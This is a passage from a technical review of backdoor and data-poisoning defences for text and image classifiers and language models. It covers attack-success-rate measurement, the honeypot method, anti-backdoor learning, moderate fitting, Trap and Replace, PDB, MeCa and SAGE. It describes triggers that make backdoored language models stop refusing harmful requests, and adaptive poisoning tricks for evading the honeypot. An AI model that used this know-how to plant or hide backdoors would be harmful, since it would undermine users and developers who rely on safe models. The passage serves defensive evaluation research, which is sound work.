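For the company, an ASR of 7% after a defence may be no more than the ordinary error rate. An ASR of 21% can't be interpreted without the floor. If the never-poisoned twin scores 20%, almost nothing of the attack is left, but if the twin scores 6%, the trigger still flips about 15 more reviews in every hundred. The twin has to go through the same defence, since the defence may cause errors on triggered text. It is also better to keep the sign of the difference than to take its absolute value, as Shen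 and colleagues do, because the absolute value makes a defended model that does better than its twin look as though it still has part of the backdoor.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

A tester who finds no successes has not shown that the true rate is zero. If each triggered input independently has probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing none in *n* inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

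p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 0 successes in 500 inputs, the upper bound on the ASR is about 0.6%, compared with 5.8% for 0 in 50. The inputs have to be independent, so placing "bb" in ten different positions in each of 50 reviews gives less information than using 500 separate reviews. For 35 successes in 500, an ASR of 7%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5.1% to 9.6%. A defended model with this result could therefore be slightly better or worse than a twin whose true rate is 6%, and the company would need more test reviews to tell.

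These bounds apply to a single trained model. They don't account for how results would vary if the company repeated the procedure with a different seed, a different selection of poisoned reviews or different trusted clean data. More test reviews make the estimate for one model more precise but don't reduce the variation between models.

Suppose a defence brings ASR to 0% in four runs and leaves it at 100% in the fifth, with 500 test reviews in each. Pooling all 2,500 results gives an ASR of 20%, with an apparent 95% interval of about 18% to 22%. None of the five models has an ASR near that range, and the pooled figure hides the fact that the defence failed completely in one run out of five.

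Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across repeated runs, such as the standard deviation or interquartile range, along with the average. With only five or ten runs, listing every result is just as easy and also shows a split like the one above. The formula for zero successes also applies to whole runs, with *n* as the number of runs and a "success" as a run in which the defence fails. If all five runs pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%, and with ten runs it is 26%. The company can easily establish that one classifier is safe from "bb", but it needs many more training runs to show that its procedure reliably produces such classifiers.

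A paper should also specify which steps were repeated. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean ASR of 0.05% over three repetitions of one repair on a backdoored CIFAR-100 model. Repeating the repair shows how stable it is on that model. To learn whether it would work as well on another model with the same kind of backdoor, a tester also has to repeat the poisoning and training.

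### Scoring generated text

A model that writes text has no fixed list of classes. The attacker may want one particular sentence, or may want the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) therefore defines ASR with an attacker's output that can be different for each input:

ASR = (number of triggered test inputs with f(T(x)) = y_atk(x)) / (number of triggered test inputs)

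The tester then needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches *y_atk(x)*. If the attacker wants a fixed sentence, a program can search for it. *BadLingual* (2025) uses an exact-match score, which requires the complete sentence to appear unchanged. This rule rarely counts a harmless answer as a success, but it misses answers that convey the same message in slightly different words. A defence that merely garbles the sentence could therefore score very well.

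Answers to harmful requests have no single correct wording to search for, so testers often search for refusals instead. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) lists 18 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I do not", and counts any answer without one of them as a successful attack. If a defence damages the model so badly that it produces nonsense, the nonsense wrongly counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. If the model apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway, the answer wrongly counts as a refusal.

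The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that uses the request and the answer to classify whether the attack succeeded. It can recognise nonsense and paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, even a perfectly clean model will have an ASR of 2%. The tester should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, use the same judge and instructions for every model, and score the never-poisoned twin's answers too, so that the floor includes the judge's errors.

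Testers also need the rate without the trigger. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 experiments on text-generating models, reports ASR both with and without the trigger. *BadLingual* similarly measures how often ordinary inputs set off the backdoor by accident. It calls this the "false rejection rate", although the measure has nothing to do with refusals. Suppose a defended model answers 12% of harmful requests with the trigger and 4% without it, while its twin answers 10% and 4%. The trigger adds eight points in the defended model and six in the twin, so the backdoor might explain only the remaining two points.

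A large difference between the two rates may not be specific to the planted trigger. In a 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe backdooring six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters so that a trigger stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Most of the models hardly ever answered such requests without the single-token trigger, and with a trigger the attack also worked on three collections of requests not used in training. The researchers then tested a list of candidate triggers and 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary. Many unrelated tokens also had high success rates, and in Qwen3 4B the planted trigger ranked around the middle.

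A test on generated text should include random words about as long as the trigger. If the trigger and the random words each stop the model from refusing 30% of the time after a defence, the trigger no longer has any special effect. The model is still unsafe, however, because almost any odd word can work as a trigger.

Finally, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and the attacker's output the next time. A tester can report the share of single answers that succeed, or the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* answers does. If each answer independently succeeds with probability *p*, the second figure is

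1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* samples 32 answers per prompt. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing the attacker's output, the chance that at least one of the 32 does is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The same model can thus have an ASR of 5% or 81%, depending on whether the tester counts individual answers or prompts with at least one success. Counting prompts also raises the ASR of a clean model. If a clean model produces the attacker's output in 0.5% of answers, it would do so at least once in 32 for about 15% of prompts.

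The calculation assumes that the attack has the same 5% chance of succeeding on every prompt. If it always works on 5% of prompts and never on the others, the rate stays at 5% however many answers the tester samples. The average success rate for single answers is 5% in both cases, so it helps to publish the number of successes for each prompt. Sampling 32 answers to each of 500 prompts still gives only 500 independent prompts for calculating a confidence bound.

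Which figure matters more depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone typing into a chatbot can retry the same prompt until it works, so one success in 32 may be enough. An attacker who hides a trigger in a document that the model will read only once gets a single attempt, so the rate per answer matters more.

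## The honeypot method for tuning on data that may be poisoned

Tang and colleagues claim that their honeypot method gives a backdoor-free model, and they report enough experiments for a reader to check much of that claim. The method trains a small classifier, the honeypot, alongside the task classifier, and the user later discards the honeypot. The method does not train the task classifier on any example that the honeypot already classifies with great confidence, because such an example is probably poisoned. Trap and Replace, an earlier defence for images, is similar but needs trusted clean data, which the honeypot method does not.

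### What the lowest layers contain

A language model such as RoBERTa processes text in a stack of layers (12 in the "base" size). Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into new numbers, called a representation. Earlier studies of BERT, a similar model, found that the lower layers mainly capture words and phrases, and that meaning becomes prominent only in higher layers. A model can recognise the word "bb" without the understanding of meaning that it often needs to judge a film review.

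Tang and colleagues tested whether this difference is large enough to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. They froze all the weights of RoBERTa-base and trained a small probing classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using SST-2 with 5% of the examples poisoned. They ran the test once with "bb" as the trigger and once with biblical style. They measured the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in the dataset. The loss is near 0 when the classifier confidently predicts that label and 0.69 when it gives two classes equal probability.

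When the probe used representations from the lowest layers, up to about the fourth, its loss was very low on poisoned examples for both triggers and much higher on clean examples. For the word trigger, it fitted the poisoned examples within 300 to 500 training steps, each an update on a batch of 32 examples.

Anti-backdoor learning also looks for examples that are easy to learn, but it judges this by how the whole model learns them. According to Tang and colleagues, this fails for pretrained language models, which learn the task before the backdoor, probably because their upper layers already contain most of what the task needs. The trigger is easier to learn than the task only for a classifier that has to rely on the model's lowest layers.

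### The algorithm

The honeypot consists of one transformer layer and an output layer, and takes the representation from the model's first layer as input. Training lasts ten epochs, or passes through the tuning set. The first epoch warms up only the honeypot, and then both classifiers train together.

The honeypot minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss:

L_GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the probability that the honeypot gives to the label in the dataset, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. Its effect is easiest to see from the gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the honeypot's weights θ:

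∂L_GCE/∂θ = −p^(q−1) · ∂p/∂θ = p^q · ∂L_CE/∂θ

Each example's ordinary influence is thus multiplied by p^q. With *q* = 0.5, the factor is 0.99 for an example with *p* = 0.98 and 0.32 for one with *p* = 0.10. Ordinary training concentrates on examples that the classifier still gets wrong. The extra factor reduces their influence by about two thirds and barely changes that of the easy examples. Tang and colleagues chose *q* = 0.5. When they raised *q* from 0.1 to 0.7, the honeypot fitted the poisoned examples faster and the clean ones less well, but very large values made training unstable.

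The task classifier uses ordinary cross-entropy, but only on some of the examples. For each example *x*, the method calculates

W(x) = (honeypot's cross-entropy loss on x) / (task classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps)

An example gets full weight in the task classifier's training if W(x) is above a threshold *c*, and zero weight otherwise. The standard threshold is 0.1. The table shows the calculation for two reviews when the average task loss is 0.5.

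| | Poisoned review | Clean review |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A complaint with "bb", labelled "positive" | An ordinary review with its correct label |
| Honeypot's probability for the label | 98% | 52% |
| Honeypot's loss | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| W | 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.5 = 1.3 |
| Weight with c = 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The separation tends to reinforce itself. Clean examples improve the task classifier, which lowers its average loss and raises W for clean examples further above the threshold. Tang and colleagues plotted W during training and found that its averages for clean and poisoned examples had clearly separated after 500 steps.

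However, a falling average task loss also raises W for poisoned examples. If the average fell from 0.5 to 0.15 while the honeypot's loss on the poisoned review stayed at 0.02, W would rise to 0.13 and the review would re-enter training. Poisoned examples stay excluded only if the honeypot's loss on them keeps falling as the task classifier improves.

The hard cut-off does not seem to be essential. With two smoother functions, a sigmoid and a capped linear one, the word trigger had success rates of 6.83% and 6.77%, against 6.56% with the cut-off. The sigmoid result is odd because a standard sigmoid of W − c would give the poisoned review in the table a weight of 0.49 and the clean one 0.77, so the poisoned review would still influence training. Tang and colleagues may have used a steeper version, which anyone reimplementing the method should check.

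### Results on poisoned tuning sets

The main experiments use the base and large sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. The datasets are SST-2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and OLID, a collection of social media posts labelled as offensive or not. All four attacks are dirty-label attacks, and every figure is an average of three runs with different seeds and a randomly chosen target class. These are the results for RoBERTa-base:

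| Trigger | SST-2 clean accuracy, undefended | SST-2 clean accuracy, honeypot | SST-2 ASR, honeypot | IMDB ASR, honeypot | OLID ASR, honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 94.61% | 93.71% | 6.56% | 5.60% | 11.45% |
| Sentence | 94.38% | 92.39% | 7.71% | 6.56% | 4.83% |
| Biblical style | 93.92% | 93.15% | 20.87% | 19.36% | 29.18% |
| Syntax | 94.49% | 93.34% | 22.90% | 22.70% | 28.40% |

Without a defence, each of these attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. With moderate fitting, the best of the five other defences compared on SST-2, attacks still succeeded 16.35% of the time with the word trigger and about 60% of the time with the style and syntax triggers. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points on SST-2 and by up to 2.4 points on OLID.

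The results are also stable. Across all four models, the highest average ASR was 30.12%, and the standard deviations were 5 points or less, so none of the 144 defended runs can have ended with a fully working backdoor. Treating those runs as one sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the rate of complete failure, for these attacks and settings only.

It is harder to tell how much of the backdoor is left. Tang and colleagues point out that their ASRs are far below 50%, the rate for random guessing between two classes. The ASR floor is a better comparison, but they did not measure it. For the word trigger, the error rate on ordinary reviews can stand in for the floor, because "bb" has no meaning that could mislead a clean model. The defended classifiers mislabelled 6.29% of ordinary reviews on SST-2 and 6.28% on IMDB. Both rates are very close to the ASR, so the word trigger had little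 or no effect of its own.

For the syntax trigger, the error rate of an unpoisoned model has to come from other studies. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a related defence that trains a shallow model to capture the trigger. Their unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label to 25.22% of syntax-triggered SST-2 sentences, and Shen and colleagues reported almost the same figure for BERT. The honeypot's 22.90% with RoBERTa-base and 29.00% with BERT-base could therefore be mostly or entirely ordinary error.

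The OLID result is less reassuring. After the honeypot defence, the syntax attack still succeeded 28.40% of the time. Liu and colleagues' clean model gave a floor of only 5.33% for the same kind of attack on OffensEval, a competition dataset built from the OLID posts. Part of this gap may come from the choice of target class. Their clean model mislabelled 16.53% of all posts but gave the attacker's label to only 7.11% of those with the word trigger, so its error rate in the other direction must be well above 16.53%. Tang and colleagues chose the target class at random, so their floor could be several times higher. Without a model trained the same way on clean data, it is impossible to say how much of the 28.40% is due to the backdoor.

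The clearest sign of a surviving backdoor comes from a small image experiment. Tang and colleagues took a VGG-16 model pretrained on ImageNet, put the honeypot after its first pooling layer, and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The triggers were a faint white square in one corner and a faint black line along the bottom. The defence reduced their ASR from 100% to 8.81% and 10.81%, with clean accuracy of about 92%.

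These rates resemble the 6.56% for film reviews, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If the 8% of ordinary errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, fewer than 1% of images are misclassified as the target class. A faint 3 × 3 square is unlikely to raise that to 8.81% in a model without a backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own honeypot defence with the same triggers, network and dataset, and it reduced the rates to 0.01% and 0.14%. Since the rates can fall close to zero, the original honeypot most likely left part of the backdoor in place.

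### Sensitivity to the settings

The threshold *c* has a fairly narrow working range. These are the results for RoBERTa-base with the word trigger:

| Threshold *c* | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 ASR | IMDB clean accuracy | IMDB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.57% | 34.57% | 93.37% | 46.32% |
| 0.1 | 93.71% | 6.52% | 93.72% | 5.60% |
| 0.2 | 93.32% | 6.34% | 93.01% | 6.99% |
| 0.4 | 83.54% | 13.42% | 87.34% | 18.56% |
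| 0.8 | 67.10% | 30.28% | 63.11% | 34.75% |

At 0.05, some poisoned examples get through and the backdoor partly returns. At 0.4 and above, the method throws out so many clean examples that the task classifier becomes inaccurate. The ASR rises again there, probably because the classifier makes more mistakes in general rather than because of the backdoor. At 0.8 on SST-2, the classifier mislabels 32.90% of ordinary reviews, so it will also mislabel about that share of reviews with a meaningless word in them.

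A user can easily notice a threshold that is too high, because clean accuracy collapses. A threshold that is too low lowers accuracy by only 0.14 points on SST-2, far less than the variation between seeds. Tang and colleagues used 0.1 for every dataset, including CIFAR-10, so that value works across datasets to some extent. However, 0.1 is also at the lower edge of the range that worked.

The length of the warm-up is even harder to choose from clean accuracy. On SST-2, the ASR was 100% with 100 or 200 warm-up steps, 8.64% with 400 and 5.37% with 1,000. On IMDB, 200 steps were enough. When the warm-up is too short, the honeypot's loss on poisoned examples is still high, W is above the threshold, and the task classifier learns the backdoor. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was highest, at 94.72%, in the 200-step run, where the defence failed.

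Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by warming up for a whole epoch, but the number of steps in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. The film-review company has 10,000 reviews, so with batches of 32 an epoch is 313 steps, which is between the 200 that failed and the 400 that worked on SST-2. The company would do better to set a minimum of about 1,000 steps, or a little over three epochs. It is also unclear which model the warm-up figures describe, because the paper names RoBERTa-base, but at 2,000 steps the accuracy and ASR on both datasets are identical to the main results for RoBERTa-large.

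The honeypot works better on lower layers, as the probing experiment would suggest. On SST-2 and IMDB with word triggers, ASR was below 10% when the honeypot was on any layer up to the third, and it rose from the fourth layer to the sixth. Higher layers contain more information about the task, so a honeypot there can also fit clean examples, and its loss is a less reliable sign of which examples are poisoned.

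The poisoning rate made little difference for the word trigger, with ASR staying between 6.30% and 7.81% as the rate rose from 2.5% to 12.5%. For the style trigger, the table lists an ASR of 23.95% at a rate of 7.5% and 28.70% at 12.5%, although Tang and colleagues write that it stays below 15% across the same range. The table is more believable because the main result, at a rate of 5%, is 20.87%. It suggests that the defence against style triggers weakens as the poisoning rate rises. Clean accuracy also fell to 90.90% at 12.5%.

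### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who knows about the honeypot would try to make the poisoned examples harder to learn from the first layer. Tang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with RoBERTa-base and a sentence trigger, and then combined them:

| Attack | ASR, undefended | ASR, honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| As few poisoned examples as possible while keeping the undefended ASR above 90% | 90.14% | 7.56% |
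| Correct labels on half of the triggered examples | 93.89% | 18.31% |
| Three random words from "I watched a 3D movie" in training, the whole sentence in testing | 100% | 10.23% |
| All three combined | 91.22% | 24.90% |

Using fewer poisoned examples did not help the attacker, but labelling half of them correctly did, because the trigger then no longer predicts the label reliably, which lowers the honeypot's confidence. The combined attack reached 24.90%. The first attack in the table gives a rough upper limit for ordinary error on text with this trigger, so around 17 of those 25 points are probably due to the backdoor. That is about one review in six, which may well be enough for an attacker.

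All three techniques come from earlier work against defences that look for separate clusters of poisoned examples. They also make the honeypot less effective, but none uses the formula for W. An attacker could, for instance, train a copy of the honeypot and keep only the poisoned examples on which its loss is high. These experiments therefore give a lower limit on what an informed attacker can achieve.

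### When there is no poison to absorb

Tang and colleagues' claim also covers tuning sets without poison, but they tested none. Even the adaptive attack, which used as few poisoned examples as possible, needed enough of them to create a working backdoor.

On a clean tuning set, the honeypot still goes through its warm-up, and its loss function still favours whatever is easiest to learn. The easiest examples are now ordinary reviews whose label is clear from a word or two. Suppose a review reads "terrible, just terrible", and the honeypot gives "negative" a probability of 97%. The honeypot's loss is 0.03. With an average task loss of 0.5, W is 0.06, so the task classifier skips the review as if it were poisoned. At that stage of training, it skips every review whose label gets a probability above about 95% from the honeypot.

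For film reviews, the damage may be small. The task classifier can learn what "terrible" means from longer and more ambiguous reviews, and RoBERTa has already learned much of its meaning in pretraining. The exclusion may also shrink over time. If the average task loss falls to 0.1, only examples above 99% are still excluded. Poison can slow this fall, because the task classifier's predictions differ from the labels of the poisoned examples. If the average includes those examples, a 5% share with a loss of 3 each adds 0.15 to it. Without poison, the average can fall further, and more of the easy examples return to the task classifier's training.

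Other tasks could suffer more. In a collection of emails, nearly all the spam might contain one of a few stock phrases. The honeypot could then become confident about almost the whole class, leaving the task classifier with hardly any spam to learn from. If spam is rare, overall accuracy would barely fall. A test on clean data therefore needs to report accuracy for each class and the share of examples with zero weight.

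The defence of Zhu and colleagues adds a short side branch to an image network, trains both together from scratch and then removes the branch. With no poison in the training data, clean accuracy fell from 91.19% to 90.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.33% to 98.90% on traffic signs, so a honeypot can be nearly harmless on clean data. Anti-backdoor learning, by comparison, reduced accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 set to 70.35%.

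This result does not carry over to the original honeypot, because the two methods treat easy examples in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues give an example more weight in the main network's training when the side branch is confident about it, so that the main network can learn any clean examples that the branch learned first. Additional loss terms keep the two parts from making the same predictions, which keeps the backdoor out of the main network. When they replaced the confidence-based weights with fixed, equal ones on data poisoned with BadNets, the backdoor was still absent, but clean accuracy was 82.22% instead of almost 90%. They attribute the drop to clean knowledge that remained in the side branch. The method of Tang and colleagues can return easy examples to the task classifier only through the fall in the average loss.

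Even with the better rule, accuracy can drop much more in one class than it does on average. Compared with a model trained on clean data, the defence of Zhu and colleagues on poisoned CIFAR-10 data lowered overall accuracy by about one point, but it lowered accuracy in class 0, the attacker's target, from 90.80% to 84.40%.

Later work has not supplied the missing run for the original method. Zhu and colleagues include the method in one comparison, on the two image triggers, but their figures match the original ones to two decimal places, so they most likely copied them. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) repeats that the honeypot helps whether or not poisoned samples are present, but the lower success rates it cites for the four kinds of trigger all come from poisoned data.

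Running the method at a poisoning rate of zero would take little extra work. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which presents a different defence for training on poisoned images, includes such a run. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.86% to 86.04%, and the trigger "succeeded" on 0.66% of images, which the paper attributes to ordinary misclassification. This one extra condition measured both the accuracy lost on clean data and the floor for attack success rate (ASR).

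The main honeypot experiments took 144 defended runs. A clean-data version would take only 36, with three seeds for each pairing of the four models and three datasets, because a tester can try all four triggers on every finished model. Another 36 runs of ordinary fine-tuning would show how much the defence reduces accuracy. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that, on poisoned film-review data, the method nearly eliminates word triggers and greatly weakens the other three kinds.

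### When the base model already has a backdoor

Tang and colleagues start from a clean base model in every experiment. Zhu and colleagues found that the representations of BadNets-poisoned examples formed a fairly separate group in a ResNet-18 pretrained on clean images, but were mixed with those of clean examples in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the poisoned data. A defence that relies on this separation is therefore likely to be less effective without a clean base model.

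The honeypot method doesn't directly correct a backdoor that is already in the base model. Giving an example a weight of zero stops the task classifier from learning its label, but doesn't teach the classifier the opposite label. Suppose the film-review company downloads a model that already labels reviews containing "bb" as positive, and its tuning set contains the same poison. Even if the honeypot identifies all 500 altered reviews and the task classifier skips them, none of the remaining 9,500 contains "bb", so training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. The backdoor might still fade as fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but the honeypot wouldn't contribute to this.

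## Other ways to tune on untrusted data

The honeypot method assumes a small classifier can learn to recognise poisoned examples using a model's lowest layers. Other defences make different assumptions about the poison, and each fails when its assumption is false.

| Defence | Assumption about the poisoned examples | Needed besides the tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | The model learns them before the clean ones | A share of examples to set aside, well below the poisoning rate |
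| Moderate fitting | The model learns them after the clean ones | A stopping point between the two |
| Trap and Replace | A small part of the network can absorb them | A small set of trusted clean data |
| PDB | A second backdoor can override theirs | A trigger of the defender's own |
| MeCa | Small perturbations affect them less than clean ones | Extra training runs |
| SAGE | They resemble poisoned examples already found | About 20 verified clean examples, two poisoned ones and a separate feature extractor |
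| Meta-Sift | They rank lower than clean ones | The size of the clean subset to select |
| Partition voting | The attacker changed only a few | One model for each part of the data, and a clean base model if the models share one |

### Poison that the model learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. For all nine attacks they plotted, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

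ABL first widens this gap. For 20 of its 100 epochs, it replaces each example's ordinary loss ℓ with

L = sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

While ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises ℓ. The loss on clean examples therefore tends to stay near 0.5, where the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. The loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that many end up well below 0.5. ABL then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on the examples set aside.

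Most of the poisoned examples are still in the training data during this second stage, but unlearning a few of them can be enough because they all link the same trigger to the same target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. With half of the data poisoned, it still reduced the ASR of BadNets to 4.98%. Deleting suspicious examples worked less well. When Li and colleagues removed the most suspicious 20% and retrained from scratch, BadNets succeeded 11.21% of the time, compared with 3.04% with ABL.

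Tang and colleagues adapted ABL to text and found that it mostly set aside clean examples. Across three values of γ and three lengths for the first stage, 2.1% to 15.6% of the examples it set aside were poisoned. If the poisoning rate was 5%, as in most of their experiments, random selection would have given 5%. At that rate, ABL did worse than chance after one epoch with γ = 0.5, as one would expect if the model learns the task before the backdoor. Longer first stages improved the selection to about three times chance.

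For the film-review company, 1% is 100 reviews. Even if 15.6% of those were poisoned, ABL would unlearn 84 correctly labelled reviews along with 16 poisoned ones, and leave the other 484 poisoned reviews in training. In Tang and colleagues' tests, word and sentence triggers still succeeded between 67% and 91% of the time.

The reason is probably pretraining, rather than anything specific to text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a traffic-sign classifier from a clean base model, and it showed the same problem with BadNets poison. Even when the tuning set is clean, ABL sets aside 1% of it to unlearn, so everything it unlearns is part of the task.

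### Poison that the model learns last

According to Zhu, Qin and colleagues in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), a pretrained language model first learns patterns that most training examples share and learns the trigger only later. They tried to keep the model in the first stage by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or reducing the model's capacity.

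To reduce capacity, they froze the base model and trained only small added modules. A bottleneck network generates all the weights *V* of these modules together:

V = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E)))

Here *E* is a trainable vector, Proj₁ compresses it to *d* numbers, σ is an activation function and Proj₂ expands the result into the weights. With adapters, a common type of added module, reducing *d* from 32 to 4 lowered the word trigger's ASR on SST-2 from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

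A narrow bottleneck probably works by making each training step smaller, which would make it another way of lowering the learning rate. It probably doesn't limit what the model can represent, because Proj₂ is trainable and has at least one weight for every weight it generates, so it could produce any setting of the modules even with *d* = 1.

Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to a frozen model, defends poorly under normal settings. *P2P* (2025), a paper on a defence for large language models, describes moderate fitting simply as low-rank adaptation, so a tester who follows that description and only switches on LoRA has not tested moderate fitting.

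Moderate fitting did not work for every trigger. On AG's News, shorter training and lower learning rates barely reduced the syntax attack's ASR. Zhu and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing changes news texts so much that the model learns the trigger early. Tang and colleagues later compared moderate fitting with their honeypot on three datasets, using the default settings of a public toolkit. Moderate fitting left an ASR of 16–21% for the word trigger, 36–69% for the sentence trigger and 59–77% for the style and syntax triggers. A better stopping point might have improved these results, but a real user would have trouble finding it from clean accuracy, which changed by less than one point in the adapter experiment while ASR changed by 89.

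The right stopping point probably also depends on the poisoning rate. In Li and colleagues' image models, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher rates. If language models behave similarly, a schedule that is short enough at 1% poison may be too long at 10%.

Moderate fitting stops training early even when the tuning set is clean, though it does not discard or relabel any examples. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, moderate fitting on poisoned data lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The drop should be similar with clean data, because the limits on training are the same. The model may lose accuracy mostly on unusual examples, such as sarcastic reviews, which it also tends to learn late.

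A tester can check in advance whether ABL or moderate fitting could work. Since the tester knows which examples are poisoned, they can train without a defence and record the average loss on poisoned and clean examples at each step. If the two losses fall together, there is little difference between them for either defence to use.

### Poison that the defender traps or overrides

A defender can also let the network learn the backdoor and then replace the part that contains it. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide an image classifier into a large stem and a small classification head with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They add a second head that has to reconstruct the original image, then train all three parts on the poisoned data with the loss

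L = L_classification + λ · L_reconstruction

The reconstruction task forces the stem to keep detailed visual information, so it cannot specialise in detecting the trigger. The classification head has no such constraint, so it should learn most of the link between the trigger and the target class. The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on a small set of trusted clean data.

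The stem may still represent the trigger, since it has to reconstruct images that contain it. The defence only requires that the new head not classify triggered images as the target class. If the stem maps the trigger close to features of that class, a head trained only on clean images will inherit the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks on three image datasets. Compared with the best earlier defences, their method lowered ASR by up to 20.57 points on CIFAR-10 and raised clean accuracy by 3.14 points on average. The stem started from random weights, so these results don't show how well the trap would work in a pretrained model.

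Even when the dataset is clean, the defender discards a good head and trains its replacement on far fewer examples. The stem benefits from all of the data, but the model loses the fine distinctions that only the old head had learned.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes PDB as a defence in which the defender plants a second backdoor during training that overrides any backdoor from the poisoned data. The defensive backdoor responds only to its own trigger, so that trigger has to be present when the model processes real inputs. The attacker's backdoor may therefore still be in the weights. A tester should measure ASR with and without the defensive trigger. If ASR is low with it and high without it, PDB is suppressing the attacker's backdoor rather than removing it.

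Using PDB on clean data produces a model with one backdoor instead of none. This need not lower accuracy much, but the user has to keep the defensive trigger secret and apply it correctly every time.

### Poison that a filter can find

Filters try to remove the poison before the final model learns from it. The framework in *Mellivora Capensis*, called MeCa, needs neither trusted clean data nor the poisoning rate, and has three stages:

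1. It applies small adversarial perturbations, which are changes designed to alter a model's prediction. Poisoned examples resist them better than clean ones, so the examples that change most easily form a small, probably clean set.
2. It makes a backdoored model unlearn this set and retrains it on the rest. The result should respond to the trigger but perform badly on the task. MeCa treats every example that this model misclassifies as clean and every other example as poisoned.
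3. It trains a new model on the clean examples, then gives the suspected ones new labels and uses them for further fine-tuning.

*Mellivora Capensis* reports an average ASR of almost 0% across four image datasets and eight attacks, three of them adaptive. When the data contains no poison, the model from the second stage will still classify some ordinary examples correctly, and MeCa will wrongly flag them as poisoned. MeCa relabels these examples instead of deleting them, so its mistakes produce some wrong labels but lose little data. This may be why accuracy fell by less than two points in the clean CIFAR-10 run.

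The second stage resembles Confusion Training, an older filter that trains on the suspicious data together with randomly mislabelled clean examples. The wrong labels disrupt the task but leave the trigger's link to its target class intact, so the examples the model still gets right are probably poisoned. Confusion Training did badly against several recent clean-label attacks, so MeCa's near-zero average can't count as a general result until MeCa is tested on the same attacks.

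Those attacks come from Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*. Their filter starts with 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned. A feature extractor, trained separately on CIFAR-100, measures the similarity *s* between images. The score for an unverified image *x* is

g(x) = Σ_poisoned exp(τ · s(x, j)) / Σ_all exp(τ · s(x, j))

The upper sum covers the two verified poisoned images, and the lower one covers all 22. SAGE removes *x* if the score is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean images as poisoned ones, *x* has to be much more similar to the poisoned images to be removed. If its similarity is the same within each group, the gap between the two similarities must be at least ln(10) / τ. With a learned τ of about 13, that is 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. Another table in the paper gives τ as 3.5 for what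 appear to be the same settings, which would raise the gap to 0.65, so this value is worth checking before reimplementing SAGE.

The main backdoor tests used four clean-label attacks, each of which poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison instead of picking them at random. FLARE, another filter in the comparison, looks for abnormal activations in all of a network's layers.

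| Attack | ASR, undefended | ASR, SAGE | Clean accuracy, SAGE | ASR, Confusion Training | ASR, FLARE | Clean accuracy, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.20% | 13.10% | 92.81% | 9.87% | 4.52% | 53.64% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.70% | 27.20% | 94.94% | 80.65% | 6.99% | 55.07% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.83% | 46.20% | 94.67% | 56.75% | 10.23% | 45.86% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.72% | 34.00% | 94.01% | 76.12% | 7.17% | 49.41% |

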